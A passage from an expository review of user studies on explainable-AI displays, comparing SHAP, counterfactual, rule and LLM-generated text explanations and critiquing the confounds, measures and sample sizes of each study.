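| Occlusion-1 text minus SHAP chart | 0.80 (0.42 to 1.19) | 0.67 (0.18 to 1.16) |
| Occlusion-1 text minus Occlusion-1 chart | 1.06 (0.19 to 1.94) | −0.09 (−0.97 to 0.79) |

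The top row compares displays that differ in representation as well as content, because about half of the Occlusion-1 displays were text and none of the SHAP displays were. Among the public, the Occlusion-1 chart did no better than the SHAP chart, while the Occlusion-1 text did about a point better than a chart of the same values. The top row's advantage in ease of understanding for the simpler Occlusion-1 content is roughly the average of the chart's advantage over SHAP, which is almost zero, and the text's, which is 0.80.

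The missing cell is SHAP text. The public's average ratings were 5.62 for the SHAP chart, 5.49 for the Occlusion-1 chart and 6.55 for the Occlusion-1 text. Here are three ratings that SHAP text could have received, with the main effects that would follow:

| Rating of SHAP text | Effect of using Occlusion-1 | Effect of using text | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.68 | −0.13 | 1.06 | Text helps both methods equally |
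| 5.62 | 0.40 | 0.53 | Text helps only Occlusion-1 |
| 4.56 | 0.93 | 0 | Text helps Occlusion-1 and harms SHAP |

All three are compatible with the published ratings. In these data, text helped the public feel they understood Occlusion-1, but this doesn't establish whether text helps with attributions in general.

Rago and colleagues left out SHAP text because they thought that SHAP values were too complex to express in manageable sentences and that a simplified version would have been unfair to SHAP. In effect, they predicted that text would help SHAP less than it would help Occlusion-1, which is the interaction the fourth cell would have tested. That cell also looks feasible, because the SHAP chart already showed a percentage for each feature, captioned as an "indicative importance only". A list of the same percentages under the same caption would have carried the same content.

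The medical students' ratings don't follow the public's pattern. Their estimated preference for the Occlusion-1 chart over the SHAP chart was 0.51, not far below their preference of 0.67 for the Occlusion-1 text over the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues suggest that text may explain the whole advantage of Occlusion-1, because only the text was significantly ahead of the SHAP chart. For the students, this relies too much on which interval includes zero. They rated the Occlusion-1 text and chart about equally, which gives no sign that text helped them, though the interval for that comparison is wide enough to include an effect of almost a point in either direction.

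That interval is wide partly because no participant saw both the Occlusion-1 chart and the Occlusion-1 text, whereas everyone saw the SHAP chart. The design therefore gave its least precise estimate for the one comparison in which only the representation changed.

The trust ratings are even weaker evidence that text was responsible. The public trusted the Occlusion-1 text 0.46 points more than the SHAP chart, and the Occlusion-1 chart 0.39 points more. The students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart 0.57 points more than the SHAP chart, but the 0.23-point difference in favor of the Occlusion-1 text was not significant. Trust did not differ significantly between the Occlusion-1 text and chart in either group.

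Even the two charts differed in more than their numbers. The SHAP chart used red and blue, while the Occlusion-1 chart used red and green. The Occlusion-1 caption described a simple change to one feature, while the SHAP caption referred to various combinations of values. The captions had to differ because the two methods' numbers mean different things, but the colours could have been the same.

The study also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant by asking them to pick the right definition from four. For SHAP, the estimated probability of a correct answer was about 32% among the public (odds of 0.46) and 24% among the students (0.32). For Occlusion-1, it was about 24% among the public (0.31) and 39% among the students (0.64). Guessing would give 25%, and only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than that. Most people could still find the most important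 feature in the displays, because they could read the ranking without knowing what the numbers measured. A preference for text or for Occlusion-1 therefore does not show that people understood the explanation correctly.

### Three contents as graphics and as text

Delaunay tested attributions from LIME, rules from Anchors and counterfactuals from Growing Fields, each in both a graphical and a text version. A control group saw the model's prediction with no explanation. Delaunay ran the study twice, once with a model that predicts a defendant's risk of reoffending and once with a model that predicts a person's risk of obesity. Each of the seven groups had 20 people per model, for a total of 280.

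Participants went through four cases. For each one, they first made their own prediction. They then saw the model's prediction, with an explanation if there was one, and picked from a list the features they thought the model had used. After that, they could change their prediction.

A crossed design needs a workable version of each type of content in each representation. The loan study's team decided against drawing rules as bars, but Delaunay drew them as stacked bars that show how the model's confidence grows as conditions are added. In one obesity example, a family history of obesity gives 50% confidence, adding an age between 23 and 26 raises it to 71%, and adding physical inactivity raises it to 90%. The text version also listed the effect of each condition.

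This makes the comparison between graphics and text much fairer, but it changes what "rule" means in the study. An ordinary Anchors rule has one precision for the whole set of conditions. The separate contributions of 50, 21 and 19 points depend on the order of the conditions, and a different order could make age look more important than family history. The counterfactuals also have an added bar or sentence showing the effect of each change. The results for rules and counterfactuals may therefore not apply to the plain versions that the software produces.

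#### Scoring the features people named

Delaunay compared the features each person selected with the features in the explanation:

- precision = features both selected and in the explanation / all features selected
- recall = features both selected and in the explanation / all features in the explanation

If an explanation contains three features and a reader selects four, including two of the three, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3.

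The type of explanation affected precision for both models (p < 0.001). For obesity, median precision was about 0.9 with rules and 0.3 with counterfactuals, a level similar to the control group's. Attributions fell in between, with medians above 0.5 for both models. Whether people saw graphics or text made no measurable difference to precision.

These scores compare the features a reader selects with those in the explanation, not those the model uses. The model's output for the loan applicant depends on both steady income and good credit history, but the anchor and the counterfactual mention only income. A reader who correctly selects both features gets a precision of 0.5 with either explanation, but 1 with a SHAP chart, which shows both. Delaunay notes that readers of counterfactuals can identify the features in the explanation but have no information about whether others matter, so they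 add features that seem plausible to them. Low precision with counterfactuals therefore doesn't show that people misunderstood the explanations or knew less about the model.

The number of features an explanation names also affects precision. In one obesity example, the attribution display named five features, the rule three and the counterfactual two. Picking at random from the model's 15 features would give an average precision of 33%, 20% and 13% respectively. The 0.9 for rules is far too high to be an effect of length, but length could explain some of the gap between attributions and counterfactuals.

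#### The interaction on recall

For the obesity model, the best representation depended on the type of explanation. People who saw text had higher recall than those who saw graphics when the explanations were attributions or rules, but lower recall when they were counterfactuals. The interaction was significant (p < 0.01), while the main effect of representation was not (p < 0.1), because the opposite differences partly cancelled out. A study that compared only average scores for graphics and text could have missed these differences.

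The same interaction did not appear for the reoffending model. Delaunay suggests that the results differ because people have more preconceptions about obesity, and because the obesity model had 15 features and the reoffending model only eight. The interaction could also be due to chance. Of the 84 tests in the analyses of understanding and trust, eight were significant at the 0.05 level, and about four would be expected to be even if nothing had any effect. The strong effects on precision are unlikely to be due to chance, but the interaction on recall needs a second study before designers rely on it.

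#### Confidence and felt understanding

Graphics raised people's confidence in their own predictions more than text did, again only for the obesity model (p < 0.01). Delaunay limited this comparison to cases where the participant had at first disagreed with the model, and interpreted the result as greater trust in graphics. The data don't fully support that interpretation, because a person can become more confident in a prediction without trusting the system more, and the final trust questionnaire showed no difference between graphics and text for either model.

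How well people felt they understood the model was unrelated to their precision or recall, perhaps partly because those scores measured how well they picked out the explanation's features, while the ratings concerned the model. But comments from the control group suggest that the ratings are also a weak measure. When Delaunay asked what was good and bad about the explanation, some people who hadn't received one answered anyway, and one wrote that it was "easy to read".

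### Points and regions in three presentations

Delaunay's three contents answer different questions, so no single answer key works for all three. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares two contents that are more similar. A point counterfactual gives exact values that would change a decision, such as an account balance of $14,000. A region counterfactual gives a range, such as a balance between $14,000 and $20,000. The researchers presented each type as numbers, sentences or a graphic in a loan scenario. Each of the 252 participants saw one of the six combinations, an average of 42 people per combination.

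Every participant answered 12 questions about what rejected applicants could do to get a loan. Those who saw regions got more answers right, felt they understood the system better and were more confident in their answers. The presentation did not significantly affect either actual or felt understanding, or how much regions improved them. It did affect how long people took to answer and how much regions raised their confidence.

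Because the design had no empty cells, the researchers can attribute the better understanding to the regions rather than to the format used to present them. Regions help because they cover a range of values. If an applicant could save $15,000, a reader who sees the region knows that this is enough, while a reader who sees the point knows only that $14,000 is enough, and a complicated model might not approve every higher balance. VanNostrand and colleagues chose a method that guarantees the desired decision everywhere in the region, since a range without that guarantee could make people confident in a wrong answer.

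Regions contain more information than points, so the study shows the benefit of giving people a range of valid values, not of expressing the same information differently. The result is still useful for a bank, because a designer choosing between adding a range and improving a graphic should probably start with the range.

In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, unlike Delaunay's, people's felt understanding and confidence predicted how well they answered. The questions may explain the difference. VanNostrand and colleagues asked about changes to an application, which is what a counterfactual describes, whereas Delaunay asked people to list features.

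### The same values in six displays

Another way to isolate representation is to put the same content into several displays. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six visualizations of a model that recommends loans:

- a waterfall plot of SHAP values, with bars stacked from a base value to the prediction
- a force plot, with the same values along a single line
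- a coloured table from ELI5, a software package for explaining predictions
- a LIME bar chart
- an Anchors rule
- ceteris-paribus profiles, which plot how the prediction would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same

The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was heavily biased, and recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Participants saw three men, three women, and a man and a woman who were identical except for sex but received different recommendations. Each of the 438 participants saw only one type of visualization.

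The researchers gave all six visualizations the same feature order and contribution values, using SHAP's order as the default. The "LIME" condition therefore tests LIME's style of chart with these shared values, and its results don't show whether LIME is a better explainer than SHAP.

People answered questions about the model's decision, the most important feature and the direction of each feature's influence. They also rated their trust and answered questions about whether the model was fair. These are the average total scores:

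| Visualization | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The large drop in comprehension is between the four attribution displays and the other two, which show different content. Anchors shows a rule, and the profiles show how sensitive the prediction is to each feature. Neither states how much each feature contributed, but two of the three comprehension questions are about contributions. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that showing importance wasn't the main purpose of the profiles. The low scores therefore show that these displays are poorly suited to the questions, and a question such as "What would happen if she worked more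 hours?" could have reversed the order.

The four attribution displays give a better idea of the effect of representation alone, and their scores differ by only about five points. Even these displays don't have identical content. The LIME chart includes a separate bar with the probability of each decision, which participants mentioned as helpful, while the ELI5 score isn't a probability. SHAP's own charts also differ in content. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that waterfall and force plots convey more than a plain bar chart, including that the values add up to the prediction, but may be less simple.

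#### Why better comprehension came with lower trust

People who understood the model better tended to trust it slightly less (r = −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to perceived bias. In their statistical model, each extra point of comprehension goes with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.63. The direct effect of comprehension on trust was 0.05 and not significant.

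People who could read the display noticed that the model treated women worse, and trusted it less as a result. A good explanation of a biased model should have this effect. If higher trust had been the measure of success, the ceteris-paribus profiles would have ranked first, even though people who saw them understood much less and perceived the least bias.

The averages for the six displays support this account less strongly than the individual scores do. Most of the inverse relationship between average comprehension and average trust in the table comes from the two displays whose content differs from the attribution displays. Among the four attribution displays, the two averages are almost unrelated.

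Comprehension, perceived bias and trust were also all measured outcomes, so correlations between them can't show which causes which. The researchers therefore ran three follow-up experiments, each comparing two versions of a display or a model. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles also showed explicit values when people pointed at them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
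| The model was fairer | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| The display made the same bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The experiment with the fairer model is the most reassuring. People's trust rose when the model deserved more of it, while the display stayed the same and comprehension hardly changed. The last experiment is more troubling, because people trusted an equally biased model more when extra plots made the display more complicated. A bank could raise its trust ratings in the same way, deliberately or not.

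Two of these experiments also changed the content to some extent. Ceteris-paribus profiles contain enough information to estimate a feature's importance, and participants learned how to do this in a tutorial, but printed values save them the work. The printed values are new content if "content" means what the display states directly, but only a clearer representation if it means what a careful reader could work out. The extra plots in the last experiment definitely added content, because they showed predictions for other feature values. These experiments therefore show that a redesign can change trust, but not how much of the change is due to representation alone.

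### Equal information with different amounts of control

Interactive displays raise the same problem because people who can adjust an explanation often see more explanations too. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to separate control from information. They gave 64 students a version of DiCE and asked them to work out how a model used five features with meaningless names, A to E. All participants could choose from the same ten cases and request new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked for 30 minutes.

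One group always got counterfactuals made with the same settings. For the second group, the system changed the settings at random, which made some features more likely to change and excluded others. The third group controlled these settings with sliders.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
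| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

People with sliders opened about twice as many cases and counterfactual sets as those with fixed settings. But they understood the model no better, felt they understood it less, and found the task more demanding and frustrating. The three groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations.

With about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit of user control. The 95% interval for the difference in objective understanding, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.6 points in favour of user control to 1.2 points in favour of fixed settings. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for this task, but the task was fairly easy and scores were already high with fixed settings. Kölmel and colleagues point out that control might help more with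 a complicated model.

The groups also received less equal information than it appears from the design. Someone who excludes feature A and still gets valid counterfactuals learns that other features can change the decision without it. The fixed group could not request such a set. The random and user-controlled groups are better matched, because both could see counterfactuals that left out particular features, but they still didn't see the same ones. To match the information exactly, a researcher could record every set one person generates with the sliders and show the same sets, in the same order, to someone who has no sliders.

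## Comparing charts with text written by a language model

Rago and colleagues thought SHAP values were too complex to express in manageable sentences. Language models can now write such sentences in seconds, and people usually rate the result higher than a chart. But it is hard to tell whether people prefer the text format or its content, because language models usually add reasons, background and advice that the chart doesn't contain.

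### From explainer output to a paragraph

The researcher runs an explainer, prompts a language model to turn the output into a paragraph, and checks the paragraph. Participants then read it alone or beside the chart.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple prompt with an instruction, a sentence about what the model predicts, and a list of features with their values and SHAP values. For one house, the list included a living area of 2,090 square feet with a SHAP value of 16,382.07. The language model wrote that the living space raised the predicted price by about $16,400. The researcher can add a few hand-written examples to the prompt to set the style.

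In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used a much more demanding prompt. They asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction, in at most eight sentences and with a summary at the end. Asking for a plausible story can lead the language model to add reasons that SHAP never computed.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, gave the language model a picture of the chart and some background, and asked for a text in six parts, including an analogy and the practical benefits. A picture is a riskier input than a list of numbers because the language model can misread it. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, tried giving ChatGPT SHAP's waterfall plots, but it sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the person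 in question. They added definitions of both and a table of the SHAP values to the prompt.

### One set of values, two texts

The loan applicant from the earlier worked example has a steady income and a good credit history, and scores 0.90. With the average applicant as the reference, SHAP gives her income 0.26 and her credit history 0.16. A template can turn these values into text by filling in the blanks:

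> The model gave this applicant a score of 0.90. The average score is 0.48. Her steady income raised her score by 0.26, and her good credit history raised it by 0.16.

Here is an invented example of a narrative that a language model might write from the same values. The values do not support the claims in bold.

> This applicant scored 0.90, well above the average of 0.48. The main reason is her steady income, **which means she can comfortably afford the monthly payments**. Her good credit history also helped, **because people who have repaid loans before usually do so again**. **Even without a steady income, her history would have been enough for approval.** **Overall, the bank can expect her to repay the loan.**

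| Unsupported claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| She can comfortably afford the payments | The model's input records whether her income is steady, not how large it is |
| People who have repaid before usually repay again | This may be true, but SHAP values don't show why the model rewards a good history |
| Her history would have been enough | This is false: without a steady income she would score 0.3, and the bank would refuse her |
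| The bank can expect her to repay | The values explain the model's score, and the score may be wrong |

The third claim could come from the subtraction mistake described earlier, because 0.90 − 0.26 is still above the cutoff. The narrative also leaves out both SHAP values, so readers can't tell how much more her income counted than her history. If loan officers preferred the narrative to a bar chart, they might be responding to the four extra claims, the missing numbers or the sentences themselves.

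Published texts have similar problems. In Dwiyanti and colleagues' example of a patient with suspected liver disease, the text mentions alcohol as a possible cause of a high enzyme level, although the SHAP values contain nothing about drinking. In one of the loan stories by Martens and colleagues, the applicant lives in "their own house", although the applicant rents according to the data. When Martens and colleagues surveyed data scientists, five objected that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one complaint was that a narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

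### Grading the text

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) describes a way to check narratives written by a language model against the SHAP table they explain. A second language model reads the narrative and lists each feature's importance rank, direction of effect and value. A program then calculates the share of these that match the table. Any reason the narrative gives for a feature's effect goes into a separate list of assumptions, which the program can't check. For example, a narrative might say that a football team's two goals raised its predicted chance of having the man of the match because goals help a player stand out. The program can check the number of goals and the direction of their effect, but the reason is an assumption.

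To check assumptions, they tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is under a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". This may catch absurd statements, but a sensible assumption can still be unrelated to the model being explained. The loan narrative would also pass the other checks, because it gets the order, directions and values of both features right. Its false sentence about approval describes a different applicant, one without a steady income, who has no row in the SHAP table.

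Zytek and colleagues had GPT-4o grade texts that GPT-4o had also written, using separate prompts. The grader scores accuracy and completeness as follows:

| Grade | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contains an error in a value or direction | Leaves out at least one feature |
| 1 | Everything stated matches the explanation | Names every feature, but not every value or direction |
| 2 | – | Gives every feature with its value and direction |

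A text can be accurate without being complete. It doesn't have to include the SHAP values to get the top grade for completeness, so the loan narrative would get that grade. The system also grades fluency, by comparison with the hand-written examples, and conciseness, by counting words per feature. With the weights in the paper, each of the four grades is worth up to 4 points, for a maximum of 16. An inaccurate text can still score 12, so a researcher should reject it whatever its total.

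On 50 texts with human labels, the grader agreed with people about accuracy 96% of the time. It accepted one of the 16 inaccurate texts and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. But the researchers adjusted the grading prompt on these same 50 texts until agreement was high enough, so agreement on new texts is probably lower.

The grader did have trouble with new texts. In the two best settings, it marked every narrative in one set about PDF files as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues suspect phrases such as "the larger file size", which the grader couldn't verify because it had no information about typical sizes. The writer had none either, so the grader's marks were arguably correct. One of the hand-written examples for this set calls a total size of 7 KB large. Including each feature's average in the prompt, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues do, would give both the writer and the grader a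 value to compare with.

Such examples may also explain why accuracy seemed to fall as style improved. Without any examples in the prompt, the grader judged all narratives accurate. With one hand-written example, it judged 82% accurate, and the narratives were much shorter and closer to the desired style.

In another case the grader rejected a correct text. According to the SHAP values, having no odour made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous, and the narrative repeated this. Zytek and colleagues speculate that the language model was being cautious about poison. A grader that rejects surprising explanations would be a particular problem in a user study, because it would remove the cases where people most need an explanation.

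They suggest that a live system should show the ordinary chart whenever a text fails. That is sensible for a product, but in an experiment it would give the text group charts for the hardest cases. Researchers should instead correct the text by hand or drop the case from all groups. A typical study uses few enough cases for a person to check every sentence. This is still worth doing, although newer language models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did.

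### What readers' ratings show

Besides the studies by Truss and colleagues and by Dwiyanti and colleagues, two others collected ratings of generated text. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed clinical experts several explanations of a model that predicts psychosis risk from interview transcripts. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP plots with "data stories" about predicted house prices. All four studies measured only participants' perceptions, not whether they could answer questions about the model correctly.

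| Study | People | Comparison | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truss and colleagues | 128 online participants | Seven visualizations, without and with text | Understanding 3.61 and 3.96, trust 3.76 and 4.01 |
| Dwiyanti and colleagues | 5 laypeople, 2 doctors | SHAP chart alone, with generic text, with contextual text | Laypeople 1.55, 2.64 and 3.28; doctors 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2 |
| Fong and colleagues | 28 clinical experts | Seven formats | From 2.18 for bars of single words to 4.32 for symptom bars with a narrative |
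| Chao and colleagues | 379 valid questionnaires | SHAP plots and data stories | Easy to understand: 66.0% and 76.1% for one type of question, 66.5% and 74.3% for another |

The averages are on five-point scales.

Truss and colleagues ran the most carefully planned of these experiments, which they registered in advance. Each participant saw all seven visualizations both with and without text, in two blocks whose order varied. Text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points (95% interval 0.27 to 0.43) and perceived trust by 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33). Perceived understanding rose for all seven visualizations, which included SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a circuit board. But participants rated their agreement with only one statement for each outcome, such as "I understand how the model works".

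The time people spent on each page suggests that many didn't read the text. The explanation of the circuit board has almost 200 words, yet the median time on that page was 14.8 seconds with the text and 16.0 seconds without it, including the time to enter the ratings. Rated understanding also rose most for this visualization, by 0.53 points. In an earlier round with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, the overall median time on a page rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds with text, but the ratings rose only slightly more than in the main study. People may feel that they understand a model better simply because there is a well-organised explanation next to the chart.

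The circuit-board text also includes evidence that the heatmap doesn't. According to its last paragraph, such heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. This improvement is a good reason to trust the system more, even if the text didn't make the heatmap clearer. The prompt included an instruction to report such improvements where available. Truss and colleagues found that trust rose mainly among people whose perceived understanding also rose, and acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could produce an illusion of understanding.

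Dwiyanti and colleagues included an extra condition in which ChatGPT explained the chart without any background. That explanation accounted for more of the laypeople's improvement (1.09 points) than the added context did (0.64). But with only five laypeople, one or two generous raters could produce either figure. The contextual version also gave the features clearer names, so the text was not the only change.

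In the psychosis study, what an explanation showed seems to have mattered more than whether it included text. The experts rated a bar chart of influential words at 2.18 and a bar chart of symptoms, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt, at 3.71. Adding a written narrative to the symptom chart raised its rating to 4.32. A single sentence, selected by its SHAP values from a summary of the interview, scored 4.25 on its own, and a newly written narrative scored 4.08. The top four formats did not differ significantly, so the study provides no evidence that writing a narrative was worth the risks. An automatic check found contradictions in 6.76% of the narratives' statements.

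The data stories by Chao and colleagues are mostly template text. A language model writes only the conclusion. The stories also include the SHAP plots, so the comparison is between plots alone and plots with text. Adding the text raised the average rating for ease of understanding by about 0.15 points.

One published conclusion, written by the Qwen3 model, attributes a higher-than-average price mainly to the number of rooms and two features of the area. According to the SHAP values given for this question, the number of rooms lowered the predicted price by $1,770 and the other two features raised it by $1,020 and $750, so the three had no net effect. Most participants called the stories useful, but usefulness ratings can't show whether anyone noticed a mistake like this.

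### Tests of understanding and decisions

Martens and colleagues tested whether 68 people understood the explanations by asking them four questions about loan decisions, once with a generated story and once with a SHAP plot.

| Task | Story | SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how changes to two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
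| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the credit decision (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The prompt had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, which makes the 50-point gap on the first task less impressive. Readers of the story could look for the answer that resembled its last lines, while readers of the plot had to summarize it themselves. The eight questions also all used different applicants, so some of the differences could come from easier or harder cases.

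The second task is closer to a test of understanding the model. The story's advantage here was 16 points, but its cause is unclear. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values don't reliably show whether raising a feature would raise the score. People may have answered from common sense, which the reasons in the story encouraged. That would fail if the model did something unexpected, such as lowering an applicant's score for repaid loans.

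In the same survey, 72.1% of people favoured the stories for speed, although they took 10.6% longer on average to answer with them.

None of this shows that people make better decisions with generated text. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested that with 320 people. Each person judged 20 cases from one of two datasets, deciding either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw a neutral, a somewhat persuasive or an extremely persuasive one.

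The explanations changed how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03) but did not measurably change how often they were right (p = 0.44). Even the neutral text significantly increased how often people followed the prediction. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones in every condition, but explanations raised the rate for incorrect predictions at least as much as the rate for correct ones. About 30% of people in both the prediction-only and neutral-text groups were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% in the persuasive-text group, though this difference was not significant.

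In the experiment, GPT-4o made the predictions itself and then wrote reasons for them. There were no charts and no explainer, so the results don't show how people would use a text based on SHAP values. They do show that a fluent explanation can make people agree more with predictions without making them more accurate. The higher trust ratings in the study by Truss and colleagues could reflect the same tendency.

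### Controls for a fair comparison

A study that compares a chart with a generated narrative changes the representation, content, length and style at once. Adding a few conditions can separate their effects.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Chart and template text | Whether text helps when the facts are the same |
| Template text and a narrative with the same facts and length | Whether the language model's wording helps |
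| That narrative and one with added context | Whether the extra claims help |
| That narrative and a fluent but wrong one | Whether people use what the text says |

The template needs the same facts as the narrative. The simplest way to ensure this is to delete the unsupported claims from the narrative and put back any missing numbers. For the loan applicant, this leaves:

> This applicant scored 0.90, well above the average of 0.48. The main reason is her steady income, which added 0.26. Her good credit history added another 0.16.

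This version has 28 words and the template has 31, while the original narrative had 66, so matching the facts also removed most of the difference in length. Marusich and colleagues compared the reading level of their texts as well as the word counts, which is a sensible addition. The language model now contributes little, and readers who preferred the longer narrative to this version would mostly be preferring the claims that didn't come from SHAP. Some of those claims may be worth including, such as an explanation of what an enzyme does, but someone who knows the field should check them.

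To create the wrong version, the researcher can swap the two features and change nothing else, so that her good credit history becomes the main reason and adds 0.26. If people rate this text as highly as the correct one, their ratings don't show that they have understood the model. None of the four rating studies included such a text.

The researcher can then test whether participants used the text by asking which of two new applicants the model would score higher, one with only a steady income or one with only a good credit history. The model gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.3. Participants who read the correct text should choose the first, and those who read the swapped text should choose the second. If both groups choose the first equally often, they are probably relying on what they already believe about lending. The researcher should tell participants afterwards which texts were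 wrong.

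## Choosing participants, cases, control conditions and sample size

After matching the displays, a researcher still has to choose the participants, cases, control conditions and sample size. The hospital study by Brown and colleagues is a useful example because it involved practising clinicians and ended with a clear recommendation that hospitals prioritise attributions.

The 39 participants, from two university health systems, were 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who did not state a role. Another 23 people started the survey but did not finish it. The model estimated the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five patients, the clinicians learned that the model had flagged a high risk, studied a table of measurements, and ranked the five features they thought best indicated the risk. They then saw an attribution, a counterfactual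 and a rule in random order. After each one, they could change their ranking, and they rated their agreement with statements about trust and understanding from −2 to +2.

| Average per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
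| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrased.) After adjustment for order, patient and clinician background, attributions led both other types by about 0.2 points on every rating and by 0.24 to 0.31 ranking changes. All these differences were significant.

At the end of the survey, the clinicians also rated each explanation type overall. Attributions again had the highest averages, but the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. The gap in trust had not shrunk (it was 0.24 points), but the estimate was less precise because each clinician now gave one trust rating per type instead of five.

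### Testing the conclusion that attributions are best

Brown and colleagues drew all five patients from the top 5% of predicted risk, altered some measurements to raise the risk further, and had a physician on the team confirm that the cases looked realistic and high-risk. The model's warning was therefore plausible every time. An explanation that makes any warning more convincing would get the same trust ratings as one that helps clinicians tell a good warning from a false alarm. Hospitals need the second kind, and the study could have identified it only by including false alarms.

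The study also had no group without explanations. Clinicians could look at the patient's data again before revising their ranking, and some would probably have changed their minds without an explanation. They made more changes for the first patient than for later ones, and fewer after explanations shown later. The random order keeps this from favouring one type of explanation, but it is unclear how many of the changes the explanations caused.

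The comparison between types has other problems. The attributions contained more features than the other types (5.6 on average, against 3.8). They also gave each feature an importance score, which is close to an answer to the ranking task, while a rule doesn't rank its conditions. The attributions and counterfactuals appeared as line plots of the patient's measurements, but the rules appeared as text. Any of these differences could explain a lead of 0.2 points.

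A change in ranking is also not necessarily an improvement, because there was no correct ranking to compare it with. A clinician who moved an irrelevant feature to the top counted as much as one who noticed something vital. The other measures were all self-reports.

The evidence that these clinicians preferred this attribution display is better. In their written comments, 15 of 24 clinicians were positive about attributions, compared with 4 of 23 for counterfactuals and 5 of 25 for rules. Their preference is a reason to try the display in a hospital, but it isn't yet evidence that the display would improve care.

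### What interviews can establish

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist about the same three types of explanation. All 15 discussed the same patient. A model had used seven laboratory values to estimate this patient's risk of a sudden worsening of heart failure. SHAP appeared as a bar chart, three counterfactuals as a table, and an Anchors rule with two conditions as text. Twelve participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked Anchors last.

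This result agrees with that of Brown and colleagues but can't rule out the main confounds in their study, because both studies share them. In both, the attribution was graphical, the rule was text, and the attribution contained more features.

Interviews are much better at revealing why people react as they do than questionnaires, which would have reduced the following responses to a few low scores. Six participants at first mistook the three counterfactuals, which were separate alternatives, for measurements of one patient over time. Ten people thought the rule was too simple, and one said, "I already knew that." A cardiologist warned that a counterfactual with a higher haemoglobin level might lead someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

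Fifteen interviews are enough to find common misreadings, but not to show how common each one is. If one in five cardiologists would misread a table in a particular way, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. Six out of 15 is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 68%. That interval also assumes a random sample, and the researchers recruited these participants through professional networks. They heard no substantially new themes after the 13th interview, which suggests that they had found most of the opinions in this group but is little evidence of the share of cardiologists who hold each one.

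Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 qualitative studies of hospital staff and were less favourable towards SHAP, whose plots staff found difficult to interpret. This may be compatible with the heart-failure interviews, in which seven of the 15 people were confused about some aspect of the SHAP chart, such as what a SHAP value is, but most called it intuitive once the interviewer had explained it. A hospital that installs the chart without training should probably expect a result closer to the review's.

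### Lay people or professionals

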